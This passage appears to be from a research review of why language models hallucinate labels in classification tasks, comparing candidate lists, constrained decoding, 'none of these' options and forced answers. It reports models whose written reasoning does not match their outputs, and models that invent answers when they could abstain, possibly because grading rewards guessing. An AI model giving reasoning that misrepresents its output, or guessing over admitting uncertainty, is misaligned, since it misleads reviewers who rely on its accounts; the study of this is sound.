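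Written reasoning isn't a dependable explanation of an output either. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasoning with the software diagrams they produced. In 180 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the most common type of hallucination was a mismatch between the reasoning and the diagram. In 20 outputs from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was a mismatch between the reasoning and the requirements. A reviewer could miss the first type by reading only the reasoning, and the second by checking only that the diagram followed the reasoning.

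### Tested causes and conjectures

These experiments concern two problems with different causes: models return labels that are not on the list, and they return valid labels without evidence.

| Change | Labels outside the list | Valid labels without support |
|---|---|---|
| Supply candidate codes | Almost disappear for most models | Wrong choices remain |
| Block unlisted outputs | Disappear by design | Can become more common |
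| Delete the correct label | Some models write their own | Models often choose a wrong one |
| List "none of these" | Not measured | Become less common |
| Require an answer | Not measured | Become more common for some models |

For long lists of arbitrary codes, there is good evidence that having to recall a code from memory is one cause of invention. The success of constrained decoding is much weaker evidence about causes, because it blocks unlisted labels regardless of why the model favoured them.

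Neither result explains why a model would output "economy" when its prompt lists "business" as one of five topics. The model may favor the wording that was most common in its training data, or the instruction may have too little influence, but these experiments didn't vary either factor while counting out-of-list labels.

Experiments show that the design of the prompt or form can cause models to put unsupported content under valid labels. Listing "none of these" as an option reduced wrong choices, and requiring an answer made GPT-5.5 invent one. The small open models invented reactions even when they could abstain, so there must also be another cause.

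Usman suggests that developers train models to follow formats more strictly than to abstain, which fits GPT-5.5's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, which could help explain why models choose a label when none fits. Both explanations remain conjectures here because the experiments changed the models' inputs and how they could answer, but not their training.
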